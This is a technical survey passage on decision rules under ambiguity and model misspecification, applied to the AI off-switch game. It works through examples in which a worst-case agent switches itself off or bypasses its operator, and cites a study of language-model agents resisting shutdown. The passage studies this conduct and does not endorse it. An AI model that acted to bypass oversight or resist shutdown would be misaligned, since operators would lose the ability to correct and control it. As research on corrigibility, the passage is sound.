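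Expected utility depends on the *independence axiom*. If someone prefers action $f$ to action $g$, the axiom requires them to keep that preference when a coin toss will decide whether they get their chosen action or a third action $h$. Several of the alternative rules weaken this axiom.

### The maxmin rule

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described a choice in which most people depart from expected utility. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on the urn with the known proportion. No single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn can explain this, because being indifferent between the colours implies a probability of one half, which would make the two urns equally attractive.

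Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, replaced the single distribution with a set $C$ and valued each action by its lowest expected utility over that set:

$$V(a) = \min_{p \in C} E_p[u(a,\theta)]$$

If $C$ contains one distribution that gives red a 40% chance and another that gives black a 40% chance, a bet on either colour from the unknown urn is worth less than a bet with an even chance of winning. Uncertainty that someone does not express as a single distribution, as with this urn, is called *ambiguity*.

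If the probability of thrift is $p$, the expected value of Rob's booking is $45 - 50p$. If Rob thinks $p$ could be anywhere from 5% to 30%, he values the booking at 30, its expected value when $p$ is 30%. He turns it down only if $C$ includes a distribution that gives thrift a probability above 90%.

Now suppose $C$ contains every possible distribution. Under the maxmin rule, the expensive hotel is worth −5, and so is a hostel that is worth −5 if Alice cares about comfort and 45 if she cares about thrift. If Rob tosses a fair coin between the two, the expected value is 20 under either objective. He therefore prefers the coin toss to either option alone, whereas independence requires him to be indifferent. Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened the axiom to *certainty independence*, which applies only when the third action $h$ has the same value in every state and so can't serve as a hedge. They proved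 that certainty independence, a preference for hedging and some standard conditions together imply the maxmin rule.

### The multiplier rule

A set of distributions has a hard edge. If Rob's set stops at 30%, a 31% probability of thrift has no influence on him at all. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed a more gradual rule in 2001. They took it from robust control, the branch of engineering that designs controllers to work even when the model of the system is somewhat wrong. Their *multiplier rule* starts from one reference model $q$:

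$$V(a) = \min_{p}\,\big\{E_p[u(a,\theta)] + \lambda\, D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\big\}$$

One can picture an opponent who chooses the probabilities $p$ to hurt Rob but incurs a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of divergence from $q$. A small $\lambda$ therefore means little trust in $q$. The divergence is the same as in Berk's theorem, with $p$ as the truth and $q$ as the hypothesis.

The minimum has a simple formula. Let $Z = E_q[e^{-u(a,\theta)/\lambda}]$, and define a new distribution

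$$p^*(\theta) = \frac{q(\theta)\,e^{-u(a,\theta)/\lambda}}{Z}$$

With a little algebra, the quantity in braces becomes $\lambda D_{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*) - \lambda \ln Z$. This is smallest when $p$ equals $p^*$, because the divergence is then zero. The opponent therefore chooses $p^*$, and

$$V(a) = -\lambda \ln E_q\big[e^{-u(a,\theta)/\lambda}\big]$$

With $\lambda = 20$, the booking is worth

$$-20 \ln\big(0.9\,e^{-2.25} + 0.1\,e^{0.25}\big) \approx 30$$

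The worst-case distribution $p^*$ raises the probability of thrift from 0.1 to about 0.575. The expected value under $p^*$ is 16.2, and adding the penalty of 13.7 brings the total to 30.

| $\lambda$ | Value of the booking | Worst-case probability of thrift |
|---|---|---|
| No limit (full trust in $q$) | 40 | 10% |
| 100 | 38.7 | 15% |
| 20 | 30.0 | 58% |
| 10 | 17.4 | 94% |
| 5 | 6.5 | over 99.9% |
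| 2 | −0.4 | nearly 100% |
| Approaching 0 | −5 | 100% |

Rob prefers booking to doing nothing unless $\lambda$ is below about 2.2. (Being wary of an action is not the same as being willing to ask about it.)

The multiplier rule violates certainty independence because it is sensitive to the size of the stakes. With $\lambda = 20$, Rob prefers a sure 31 to the booking, which he values at 30. If all the payoffs are divided by ten, he values the booking at 3.9 and prefers it to a sure 3.1. Under the maxmin rule with a 30% limit, he would value the booking at 3.0 and still choose the sure 3.1. The multiplier rule satisfies only *weak certainty independence*, under which adding the same sure amount to two actions leaves their order unchanged.

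*Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (Strzalecki, 2011) explains why the penalty takes this form. The multiplier rule belongs to a broad family of rules, called variational preferences, that attach a penalty $c(p)$ to every distribution $p$. The maxmin rule is also in this family, with a penalty of zero inside $C$ and infinity outside. Strzalecki proved that, if at least three states matter, the multiplier rule is the only member of the family that satisfies the *sure-thing principle*. Under this principle, a result that two actions share in some states should not affect the choice between them.

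The formula also shows that someone who fully trusted $q$ but had the more risk-averse utility function $-e^{-u/\lambda}$ would make the same choices as Rob among actions whose results depend only on Alice's objective. Their choices can differ when the odds are known, because Rob prefers known odds, as people often do with Ellsberg's urns. He values a lottery with a known 90% chance of 45 and 10% chance of −5 at its expected value of 40, but he values the booking at 30.

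### Smooth ambiguity

Rob may have several models and some idea of how likely each one is. Suppose he puts the probability of thrift at 10% if Alice's past choices were careful and at 30% if they were careless. The booking then has an expected value of 40 under one model and 30 under the other. In the smooth ambiguity rule of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, the better action is the one with the higher

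$$E_\mu\big[\varphi\big(E_q[u(a,\theta)]\big)\big]$$

Here $\mu$ is a probability distribution over the models, and $\varphi$ is an increasing function. For people who dislike ambiguity, $\varphi$ is concave, so each further gain in expected utility adds less than the one before.

If both models are equally likely, an ordinary Bayesian merges them into one with a 20% chance of thrift and values the booking at 35. With $\varphi(x) = -e^{-x/10}$, the smooth rule values it the same as a guaranteed 33.8. As $\varphi$ bends more sharply, the value falls toward 30, the maxmin value for these two models. The smooth rule gives up the *reduction of compound lotteries*, the principle that would let Rob replace a gamble over gambles with a single gamble that has the same overall odds.

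Klibanoff and colleagues say the rule has the advantage of separating how much ambiguity someone perceives ($\mu$) from how much they dislike it ($\varphi$). In *A Paradox for the “Smooth Ambiguity” Model of Preference*, Epstein (2010) used two thought experiments like Ellsberg's to argue that the rule does not really separate the two. The rule's defenders reply that it handles both experiments without difficulty.

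Another attraction is that Bayes's rule can update $\mu$. Van Oosten and Wang (2026), in *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*, point out that the maxmin rule alone doesn't determine how its set should change with new information. They derive the set from a distribution over models and show that the set shrinks as that distribution concentrates on one model. The extra caution then disappears. By Berk's theorem, the distribution can concentrate on one model even when every model is wrong, and Rob would then fully trust a false model of Alice. Van Oosten and Wang treat misspecification as a separate problem that needs its own allowance.

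### Minimax regret

The statistician Leonard Savage suggested a rule in 1951 that uses no probabilities. An action's *regret* under an objective is how far it falls short of the best available action under that objective, and the rule selects the action whose largest regret is smallest:

$$\min_a\; \max_\theta\; \Big[\max_{a'} u(a',\theta) - u(a,\theta)\Big]$$

If Rob books, the largest regret is 5, because a thrifty Alice would have been 5 better off without the booking. If he does nothing, the largest regret is 45, so he books. He would do nothing under the maxmin rule with every distribution allowed.

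The drawback of this rule is that an option Rob would never choose can change his decision. Suppose Alice could also sleep on a friend's sofa.

| Option | Value if she cares about comfort | Value if she cares about thrift | Largest regret without the sofa | Largest regret with the sofa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book the hotel | 45 | −5 | 5 | 65 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 45 | 60 |
| Arrange the sofa | −40 | 60 | – | 85 |

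Once the sofa is available, Rob switches from booking to doing nothing. This violates the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the axiom that the choice between two options should not depend on what other options are available.

Regret does have one advantage when the state is somebody's objective. An objective's zero point is arbitrary, since adding 20 to the value of every outcome for a thrifty Alice doesn't change what she prefers. The shift doesn't change expected-value comparisons or regrets either, but it can change what the maxmin rule chooses. The booking would now be worth 15 to a thrifty Alice, and doing nothing would be worth 20. With every distribution allowed, the maxmin rule would value the booking at 15 and doing nothing at 0, so Rob would book after all. Such a shift can also change what the multiplier rule chooses. Designers of a machine that plans for the worst case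 therefore have to set the zero point of every objective, and their choice can change what the machine does.

### A rule for people who think none of their models is right

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) distinguishes ambiguity from misspecification. A decision maker facing ambiguity doesn't know which model in a set $Q$ is correct but assumes that one of them is, while one concerned about misspecification allows that the truth may lie outside $Q$.

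Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues designed a rule for her. She has reasons for taking each model in $Q$ seriously, but she fears that all of them are wrong. She therefore considers every distribution $p$ and penalises it according to its distance from the nearest model in $Q$:

$$V(a) = \min_{p}\,\Big\{E_p[u(a,\theta)] + \lambda \min_{q \in Q} D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\Big\}$$

The order of the two minimisations doesn't matter, so Rob can apply the multiplier rule to each of his models separately and take the lowest result. With $\lambda = 20$, the booking is worth 30.0 under the model with a 10% chance of thrift and 15.6 under the model with a 30% chance, so he values it at 15.6.

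As $\lambda$ grows, distributions outside $Q$ are penalized too heavily to affect the result. In the limit, the rule becomes maxmin over $Q$, which values the booking at 30. Maxmin here guards only against uncertainty about which of the posited models is right, so it is less cautious than it may look.

Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues call a decision maker *misspecification neutral* if she follows her models whenever they agree, choosing $f$ over $g$ if every model in $Q$ gives $f$ at least as high an expected utility. They proved that a person who uses their rule is neutral if and only if she maximises the minimum expected utility over $Q$.

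Suppose a plain hotel by the station is worth 25 to Alice under either objective. The expensive hotel is worth 40 under one of Rob's models and 30 under the other, so he books it under the maxmin rule. If he fears both models are wrong and uses $\lambda = 20$, he values the expensive hotel at only 15.6 and books the plain one.

The rule comes from two rankings of actions. The first is the decision maker's considered opinion, which may leave some pairs unranked. It places $f$ above $g$ only if $f$ does at least as well under every model in $Q$, after an allowance for that model being wrong. The second determines what she does, so it must rank every pair. It agrees with the first ranking wherever the first ranks a pair, and an axiom called *caution* makes her choose a certain outcome over an uncertain action unless her considered opinion favours the uncertain one. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues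 also proved that if either ranking satisfies certainty independence, she must be neutral toward misspecification, so someone who fears misspecification has to give up that axiom.

If she doesn't require caution, she can combine her models in less pessimistic ways, such as averaging their multiplier values. Lanzani uses this rule to study people whose concern about misspecification changes as they learn. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues interpret each model's weight in the average as the probability that it is the best fit to the truth. The weight can't be the probability that the model is true, since she thinks none of them is.

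| Rule, applied to Rob's two models | Value of the booking |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, with equal weights | 35 |
| Smooth ambiguity, with equal weights and $\varphi(x) = -e^{-x/10}$ | 33.8 |
| Maxmin | 30 |
| Average of the multiplier values, with $\lambda = 20$ | 22.8 |
| Lowest multiplier value, with $\lambda = 20$ | 15.6 |

### Objectives that no penalty can reach

Alice's real objection in the earlier example was that the hotel is an hour from her meeting, which made the booking worth −30. Suppose Rob can represent this third objective, location, but both his models give it a probability of zero. The divergence $D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ includes the term

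$$p(\text{location})\,\ln\frac{p(\text{location})}{q(\text{location})}$$

This becomes infinite if $p$ gives location any probability, so the imaginary opponent can never use it. A smaller $\lambda$ brings the value of the booking down towards −5, the worst result under any objective that Rob thinks possible, but never below that to −30. If every objective he thought possible favoured the booking, no value of $\lambda$ would make him turn it down.

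Giving an objective a tiny probability lets the opponent shift more probability onto it, but this may change little. Shifting all the probability onto an objective that starts at $q(\theta)$ incurs a penalty of $\lambda \ln(1/q(\theta))$. For an objective that starts at one in a million, the penalty is about 13.8 times $\lambda$, or 276 when $\lambda$ is 20. That is far more than the opponent could gain, and Rob still values the booking at about 30 under his original model. With $\lambda = 1$, including location would lower his valuation from −2.7 to −16.2.

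The exclusion follows from one of the axioms. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues require that if every model in $Q$ is certain that two actions will have the same result, the decision maker's considered opinion must rank them equally. If a hotel next door to Alice's meeting had the same comfort and price as the distant one, only an Alice who cares about location would prefer it. Rob's models rule out such an Alice, so he would have to consider the two hotels equally good. The axiom makes sense for someone whose models may have the wrong odds but cover everything that can happen. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues note that without it, the penalty could be a different measure of distance that is not always infinite for possibilities the models rule out.

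A maxmin rule can also take location into account if the designers make its set large enough. For example, $C$ could contain every mixture that gives 95% weight to Rob's original model and 5% to an arbitrary distribution. The worst case puts the 5% on location, so the booking is worth 0.95 × 40 − 0.05 × 30 = 36.5. Rob would consider Alice's real objection but still book. He would stop booking only if the 5% weight were raised above 57%.

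All of this assumes that Rob can represent location. If he describes hotels only by price and comfort, no state in his model corresponds to an Alice who cares about the distance to her meeting, so he can't give that possibility a probability or calculate regret for it. A different penalty or a larger set wouldn't help, because every rule here takes the list of states as given. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues quote the statistician George Box's warning against worrying about "mice when there are tigers abroad". For a machine that learns preferences, a missing objective is often a bigger problem than wrong odds on the listed ones.

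### Choosing λ

The axioms don't determine the value of $\lambda$, which has meaning only relative to the units of utility. Strzalecki's theorem implies that if every utility is doubled, $\lambda$ must also be doubled to keep the same choices.

This is awkward for a machine that infers objectives from behaviour, because a mistaken assumption can change the scale of what it infers. The robot that Milli and colleagues studied assumed a person was twice as erratic as she was, which doubled its value estimates. The doubling did no harm because the robot only had to rank actions. But with $\lambda$ fixed at 20, the same doubling would make Rob value the booking at 17.4 in the original units instead of 30, so his mistake about Alice's reliability would make him more cautious about the hotel.

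Strzalecki shows how to measure $\lambda$ from bets on Ellsberg's urns. Suppose a person's utility equals the amount of money they receive, and each bet pays $100 if they win. If they value a bet on the known urn at $50 and a bet on the unknown urn at $45, their $\lambda$ is about 250. This measures how much they dislike unknown odds, which helps predict their choices. It is less useful for setting a machine's $\lambda$, because it doesn't depend on how wrong the machine's models are.

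*Detection-error probabilities*, a method that Hansen and Sargent developed with Evan Anderson, come closer to this. The modeller chooses $\lambda$ so that the worst-case model would be hard to distinguish from the reference model using the available data. Suppose Rob has records of ten travellers like Alice. With $\lambda = 20$, he has to distinguish a 10% rate of thrift from one of 57.5%, and a standard likelihood test would pick the wrong rate only about 4% of the time. The data would nearly always reveal such a large error, so $\lambda = 20$ looks too pessimistic. With $\lambda = 100$, the worst-case rate is 15.5%, and the test would be wrong about 40% of the time. Someone still has to decide what error rate is acceptable, and Strzalecki calls the method heuristic. It also requires records of people whose objectives Rob already knows.

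Designers can choose a radius instead of a penalty and consider only distributions within a certain divergence of $q$. This is easier to explain but can lead to a different choice. A radius of 0.69 gives the same worst case as $\lambda = 20$, a 57.5% chance of thrift. But the radius version adds nothing back for the penalty, so it values the expensive hotel at 16.2 instead of 30. If the plain hotel is worth 25, Rob would choose it under the radius version and the expensive hotel under the penalty version.

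It is also hard to work out from a machine's behaviour which $\lambda$ it uses. *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers* (Christensen, 2019) proved for a class of economic models that even complete knowledge of the worst-case model isn't enough to identify the reference model and $\lambda$ separately. In Rob's case, a 57.5% worst-case probability of thrift could come from a 10% belief with $\lambda = 20$ or from a 30% belief with $\lambda$ at about 43. An auditor who knew only the worst case couldn't tell whether Rob distrusted his model or had a more pessimistic one.

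The size of $Q$ raises a similar problem. If Rob adds a third model in which thrift has a 50% chance, the value of the booking falls from 15.6 to 7.3. In an earlier version of their paper, Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2021) proved that, with $\lambda$ fixed, adding models never raises the value of the best available action. Yet a larger set might give the decision maker less reason to fear that it leaves out the true model. They suggest that $\lambda$ could rise as the set grows, but give no formula. Hansen and Marinacci (2016) warn in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification* that someone who allows for too many kinds of error may find little useful to say about the decision.

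Outside knowledge can replace some of the guesswork. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026) keeps the divergence penalty but considers only distributions that satisfy known limits on the error. If Rob knew that the probability of thrift was at most 30%, he would value the booking at 33.1 with $\lambda = 20$. An incorrect limit could exclude the true distribution.

The choice of $\lambda$ is arbitrary in the sense that no fact about Alice determines it. But maximising expected utility amounts to setting $\lambda$ to infinity, which is also a choice, and an odd one for designers who doubt their model. They may not need an exact value. If Rob has only his original model and must choose between the expensive hotel and the plain one, he books the expensive one whenever $\lambda$ is above about 14.7, so his designers only have to decide whether $\lambda$ should be above or below that number.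 However, no choice of $\lambda$ can make up for leaving out Alice's meeting.

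## Whether a worst-case agent accepts being switched off

When Rob distrusted his models enough, he turned down the expensive hotel, but his only options were to book it or do nothing. In the off-switch game he can also ask Alice, and caution might lead him to ask her, switch himself off, or act before she can stop him. Researchers have mostly analysed the game for machines that maximise expected utility, but its payoffs are simple enough that we can work out what the maxmin rule does.

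### A human who never errs

If the action is worth $U$ and shutdown is worth zero, deferring to a rational human yields $\max(U, 0)$, which is at least as much as acting or stopping would yield.

The original theorem compared averages, but this comparison holds in every state separately, so it doesn't depend on how the machine weighs the states. A decision rule is *monotone* if it ranks one action at least as high as another whenever the first does at least as well in every state. Expected utility, maxmin, the multiplier rule and smooth ambiguity are all monotone, so they rank deferring at least as high as acting or stopping, whatever the prior. Minimax regret gives the same ranking, because deferring to a rational human has zero regret in every state.

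Distrust can even strengthen the incentive. Suppose again that the booking is worth 45 if Alice cares about comfort and −5 if she cares about thrift, and that Rob's original model gives thrift a 10% chance.

| Rule | Book | Ask | Gain from asking over the best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| Maxmin, with thrift between 5% and 30% | 30 | 31.5 | 1.5 |
| Multiplier rule, with $\lambda = 20$ | 30.0 | 32.7 | 2.7 |
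| Maxmin, with every distribution allowed | −5 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, Rob is indifferent between asking and switching himself off, because the worst outcome is the same either way. Any penalty for asking, however small, would make him switch himself off. Monotonicity guarantees only that asking is never worse.

All of this assumes the human knows what the action is worth, but she may not know this in the partially observable game that Garber and colleagues studied.

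### A human who sometimes errs

Now suppose the action is worth $v$ with a probability of at least $q$, and $-l$ otherwise. The human's error rate is at most $\varepsilon$, and the machine considers every combination of the two. If the true figures are $q'$ and $\varepsilon'$, deferring is worth

$$q'(1-\varepsilon')\,v - (1-q')\,\varepsilon'\, l$$

This rises with $q'$ and falls as $\varepsilon'$ rises, so the worst case for deferring combines $q$ with $\varepsilon$. Acting is worth $q'v - (1-q')l$, which is also lowest at $q$. Subtracting one worst case from the other shows that deferring beats acting when

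$$(1-q)(1-\varepsilon)\,l \;>\; q\,\varepsilon\, v$$

The left side is the expected loss that she prevents, and the right side is the expected gain that she blocks by mistake. Deferring must also beat switching off, which it does when $q(1-\varepsilon)v > (1-q)\varepsilon l$. With $v = 45$ and $l = 5$, the two conditions give these limits:

| Lowest probability that the booking is good ($q$) | Main alternative to asking | Error rate above which Rob stops asking |
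|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Booking | 1.2% |
| 0.6 | Booking | 6.9% |
| 0.3 | Booking | 21% |
| 0.1 | Booking and switching off, equally | 50% |
| 0.01 | Switching off | 8.3% |
| 0.001 | Switching off | 0.9% |

More doubt about Alice's preferences makes Rob more willing to ask, down to $q = 0.1$. The multiplier rule has a similar effect. With $\lambda = 20$ and the original model, Rob asks as long as Alice's error rate is below about 10.6%. This assumes that he distrusts only his model of her preferences and treats her error rate as known.

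Doubt about Alice herself makes Rob less willing to ask. If $q$ is 0.6 and Rob is sure that she errs at most 5% of the time, asking is worth 25.55 and booking is worth 25, so he asks. If he allows for an error rate of up to 10%, asking is worth only 24.1, so he books. Alice's error rate doesn't affect the value of booking or switching off, so Rob's caution about it only lowers the value of asking.

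Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested looking for machines that are robust to a whole class of human policies. The table shows that the class has to be fairly narrow. If it includes a human who always decides against her own interests, the worst case for deferring is $\min(U, 0)$, which is never more than acting or stopping would yield. This reverses the first result, so a machine that guards against every possible human never has a positive reason to defer.

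The maxmin rule can help with objectives that the machine's model ignored. When Rob gave 5% weight to an arbitrary distribution, so that Alice's real objection about location could count, he valued the booking at 36.5 and still preferred it to doing nothing. If he can also ask Alice, and she errs 1% of the time, asking is worth 38.1, so he checks with her. He asks as long as her error rate is below about 4.9%, compared with 1.2% under the original model.

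But if all his candidate models give the booking a value between 10 and 90, he still books without asking, as he did when he maximised expected value.

### Caution that makes the machine useless

If $q$ can be zero, Rob's set includes a distribution under which the booking is certainly bad. Under that distribution, booking is worth −5, asking is worth $-5\varepsilon$, and switching off is worth 0. Rob therefore switches himself off, even if the booking would probably have been very good. He would do the same for any other action that could turn out badly, so a designer who allowed every distribution would build a machine that does nothing.

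A small $q$ can be enough to fix the problem. If Alice errs 1% of the time, asking beats switching off once $q$ is above about 0.11%. But the required $q$ rises with the size of the possible loss. If the bad outcome is worth −10,000 instead of −5, $q$ has to be above about 69%. So a designer who adds remote catastrophes to the machine's set, which seems responsible, may have to rule out most of the pessimistic probabilities to get any work out of the machine.

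The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to cause their shutdown button to be pressed or prevent it from being pressed, even when they have to give up something they value to do so. As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates the result, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses the button will prevent the pressing, and an agent with the opposite preference will press the button itself. When $q$ can be zero, the maxmin machine prefers what it expects if the button is pressed, so it switches itself off. This looks like a safer failure than resisting shutdown, as long as shutdown itself is harmless.

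### Shutdown that may do harm

Suppose the controller of a chemical plant's cooling system is considering a change to the flow. It has two models. In model A, the change would damage equipment, a loss of 20, and the operator can switch the controller off safely. In model B, the change would be slightly useful, a gain of 5, but switching the controller off would let a reactor overheat, a loss of 100. The operator makes the wrong decision 30% of the time.

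In model B, deferring gives a 70% chance of 5 and a 30% chance of −100, for an average of −26.5. In model A, it gives a 30% chance of −20, for an average of −6.

| Option | Model A | Model B | Expected value with 90% on A | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | −20 | 5 | −17.5 | −20 |
| Defer | −6 | −26.5 | −8.05 | −26.5 |
| Switch off | 0 | −100 | −10 | −100 |

A Bayesian machine that gives model A a 90% probability defers, but the maxmin machine acts without asking, because the worst case for acting, −20, is the best of the three worst cases. It would do so even if model B had a one-in-a-million chance of being right, since probabilities don't affect its choice when the set contains every distribution.

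With only model A, the machine would switch itself off. If a careful designer adds model B, the machine bypasses the operator instead. The maxmin rule scores shutdown by its worst outcome under any of the models, and adding a model can make that worst outcome worse.

An operator who erred 30% of the time would be poor, and the machine would defer to a better one. It bypasses her only if her error rate is above 25/105, or about 24%. But this limit falls quickly as the possible harm from shutdown grows.

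| Value of shutdown in model B | Error rate above which the maxmin machine bypasses the operator |
|---|---|
| −100 | 24% |
| −1,000 | 2.5% |
| −10,000 | 0.25% |

Letting the machine randomise only partly solves the problem, because it still ignores its operator too often for the off switch to be acceptable. With shutdown worth −100 in model B, the machine can improve its worst case to −12.3 by acting without asking in about 45% of cases and deferring in the rest.

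There is some evidence that today's AI agents resist shutdown more when it would hurt someone. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) gave language-model agents decisions about their own shutdown, replacement or restriction in simulated workplaces. The study counted any attempt to prevent, delay or reverse the outcome as self-preservation, whatever the motive. A coding agent that had to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of episodes. When the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes, the agent resisted in 54%.

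The experiment doesn't test the maxmin rule, because nobody programmed these agents to use it. Many people would also want the agent to hesitate when the clinic's only notes are at stake. But the result shows that an agent's willingness to be switched off can depend heavily on what it expects to be lost.

### A human with several utilities

A human's decisions can also look erratic because she has more than one objective. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) extends the off-switch game to cover this. In a signalling game, one player has private information and sends a message to the other. Here the human sends the robot a record of her choices, such as which risotto recipes she prefers. The robot forms a probability distribution over her utility function from this record, then carries out a new option, keeps the status quo, or defers to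 her. If it defers, she compares the two options with some random noise in her judgment.

With a single utility function, Benavoli and colleagues' results match those of the original game. They also simulated 1,000 cases in which the robot learned from 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the utility function never deferred, however wrong that estimate was.

When the human has several utilities, one option *dominates* another if it is better according to all of them. Two options are incomparable if each is better on some count. For this case, Benavoli and colleagues state the following results:

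| Human | Robot | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Certain or uncertain | Nothing dominates deferring |
| Noisy | Certain | Another option always dominates deferring |
| Noisy | Uncertain | It depends on the case |

Deferring can be undominated without being best, because acting might be undominated too. The results also cover only cases where one of the two options dominates the other. Otherwise, Benavoli and colleagues say, the robot is undecided.

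This restriction is important. Suppose Alice values both comfort and convenience, and Rob thinks the hotel is equally likely to give her +10 in comfort and −8 in convenience, or the reverse. On average, booking gains her 1 on each measure. But if she approves a booking only when it is better on both measures, she would refuse in either case, so asking gains her nothing. Booking without asking therefore dominates asking, even though Alice is rational and Rob is uncertain. If Rob instead applied a worst-case rule to each measure separately, he would not book, because he would value the hotel at −8 for comfort and −8 for convenience. He would then be indifferent between asking and switching off.

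In a longer paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the same researchers show what happens if people have to choose between incomparable options. They assume that the person settles each choice by weighing her utilities against each other, and that the weights vary a little from one occasion to the next. To the robot, this looks like noise. The apparent noise is proportional to

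$$|\Delta_1 - \Delta_2|$$

where $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the differences between the options on her two utilities. It is therefore largest when the utilities pull in opposite directions.

For example, suppose Alice gives comfort a weight of 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the hotel is 10 better for comfort and 8 better for convenience, she always accepts it. If it is 10 better for comfort but 8 worse for convenience, she refuses it about 29% of the time. A robot that assumes she has a single utility function would treat these refusals as an error rate of nearly 30%, about the same as the plant operator's. It would conclude that she is least reliable when her values conflict, which is when it has most reason to consult her.

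The problem also arises in practice, because companies that train language models on human ratings usually make the raters pick one of two answers. Benavoli and colleagues recommend letting people say that they can't compare two options. This removes one source of spurious error, but the robot still needs a rule for what to do when the human says this.

They also reply to the suggestion that machines should use sets of probabilities, arguing that the imprecision belongs in the model of the human. A machine with ordinary probabilities can learn that a person has several utilities, or even that she follows a maxmin rule herself. That is a good point about learning, but it doesn't help a machine whose candidates exclude the truth, because their game assumes that the human's utility is drawn from a prior that both players know. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is unlikely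 to hold in practice.

### Fixing shutdown as the zero point

The plant controller resisted shutdown because one of its models gave it a very low value. Designers could prevent this by setting the value of shutdown to zero in every model and measuring other outcomes relative to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set it to zero "without loss of generality", which is correct for expected utility. But moving the zero point can change what the maxmin rule chooses, as it did in the hotel example.

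| Option | Model A | Model B, measured from shutdown | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | −20 | 105 | −20 |
| Defer | −6 | 73.5 | −6 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The maxmin machine now switches itself off instead of resisting, and if model B is right, the reactor overheats. The table still includes the harm from shutdown, but now as a large gain from staying on, and the maxmin rule ignores possible gains. Changing the zero point has replaced resistance with the earlier problem of a machine that does nothing.

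Whether this is an improvement depends on the job. It clearly is for a shopping assistant, because shutting one down does very little harm, but shutting down an autopilot could be fatal. When designers choose the zero point, they are in effect judging which mistake they fear more, even if they think of the choice as a convention.

### Limiting the set

The controller's extreme behaviour partly comes from allowing every probability for model B. Suppose its designers keep the original values but let the probability of B range only from zero to some upper limit. The worst case for acting is then the lowest probability of B, and the worst case for deferring or stopping is the highest. The controller switches off if the limit is below about 7.5%, defers if it is between 7.5% and 68%, and bypasses the operator if it is higher. With a limit of 50%, the worst cases are −20 for acting, −16.25 for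 deferring and −50 for stopping, so the controller defers.

That leaves plenty of room for error, but much less when shutdown could be catastrophic. If shutdown is worth −10,000 in model B, the machine defers only if the limit is below about 0.47%. Few designers could justify such a precise limit on the probability of a situation they have never seen.

Designers can also combine a limited set with the new zero point. Each option's expected value is then at its lowest when B is least likely, so the machine behaves like a Bayesian that gives B its lowest allowed probability. If that is 10%, deferring is worth 1.95, acting −7.5 and switching off 0, so the machine defers. This combination is deliberately biased towards the view that shutdown is harmless. It seems the most promising of the purely mathematical repairs, but it depends on choosing a good lowest probability. Neth's objection to relying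 on a good prior therefore still applies when a set replaces the prior.

### Using regret

Minimax regret does not depend on the zero point, and it solves at least part of the problem by preventing the machine from being useless. If the booking may be worth 45 or −5 and Rob has no probabilities for either value, his largest regret is 5 from booking, 45 from switching off, and $45\varepsilon$ from asking, where $\varepsilon$ is Alice's error rate. He therefore asks if $\varepsilon$ is below about 11%, whereas the maxmin rule would have made him switch off.

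But the plant controller still resists when it minimizes its largest regret. With an operator who errs 30% of the time, its largest regret is 20 if it acts, 31.5 if it defers and 105 if it switches off, so it bypasses her. It defers only if her error rate is below about 19%, compared with 24% for the maxmin machine.

Both results follow from the same formula. If the right decision matters by an amount $l$ in one state and $v$ in the other, minimax regret favours deferring when

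$$\varepsilon < \frac{\min(l, v)}{\max(l, v)}$$

For the controller, the two amounts are 20 and 105. The machine tolerates less error as the stakes become more unequal, and a model in which shutdown is catastrophic makes them very unequal.

### Putting the shutdown order first

Under the repairs so far, the machine still weighs shutdown against its task. Benavoli and colleagues propose taking shutdown out of that calculation. They assume that the value of obeying a shutdown order is independent of the task, so total utility is the sum of a shutdown part and a task part. They then prove that a machine can both accept shutdown when told to and avoid causing it otherwise only if the shutdown part depends on the human's order, so that shutdown is good when she wants it and bad when she doesn't.

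A machine may fail to learn from examples that the value of being off depends on whether the human ordered a shutdown. If the data don't record those orders, the machine learns one fixed value for being off, based on whichever preference was more common, and will then try to prevent or cause shutdown accordingly. Benavoli and colleagues therefore suggest building this dependence into the machine and letting it learn only the human's preferences about the task.

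Any finite bonus for obeying a shutdown order may be too small. A bonus of 100, for example, outweighs two tasks worth 45 each, but not three. An infinite bonus makes every obedient option infinitely good, so the machine can't rank a useful one above a useless one. The proposed solution is a *lexicographic* utility, which works like the alphabetical order of words. The machine first compares options by whether they obey the shutdown order, and considers the task only to break ties.

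This removes the incentive to disobey an order, however harmful the machine thinks shutdown would be. But the machine moves first in the off-switch game, so it can act before the operator gives an order, without disobeying one. Benavoli and colleagues handle the decision to defer in the second layer, where their earlier results apply, so the machine can still decide not to ask because the human makes errors. To prevent this, the first layer would also have to protect the human's ability to give the order. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* attempts something like this with its separate objective about whether the off switch works.

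A lexicographic machine will also obey a shutdown order that really is disastrous. Benavoli and colleagues accept this and argue that people should make shutdown safe in advance. An aircraft's autopilot can be switched off because a qualified pilot is there to take over, and a system without a human operator should move to a fail-safe state.

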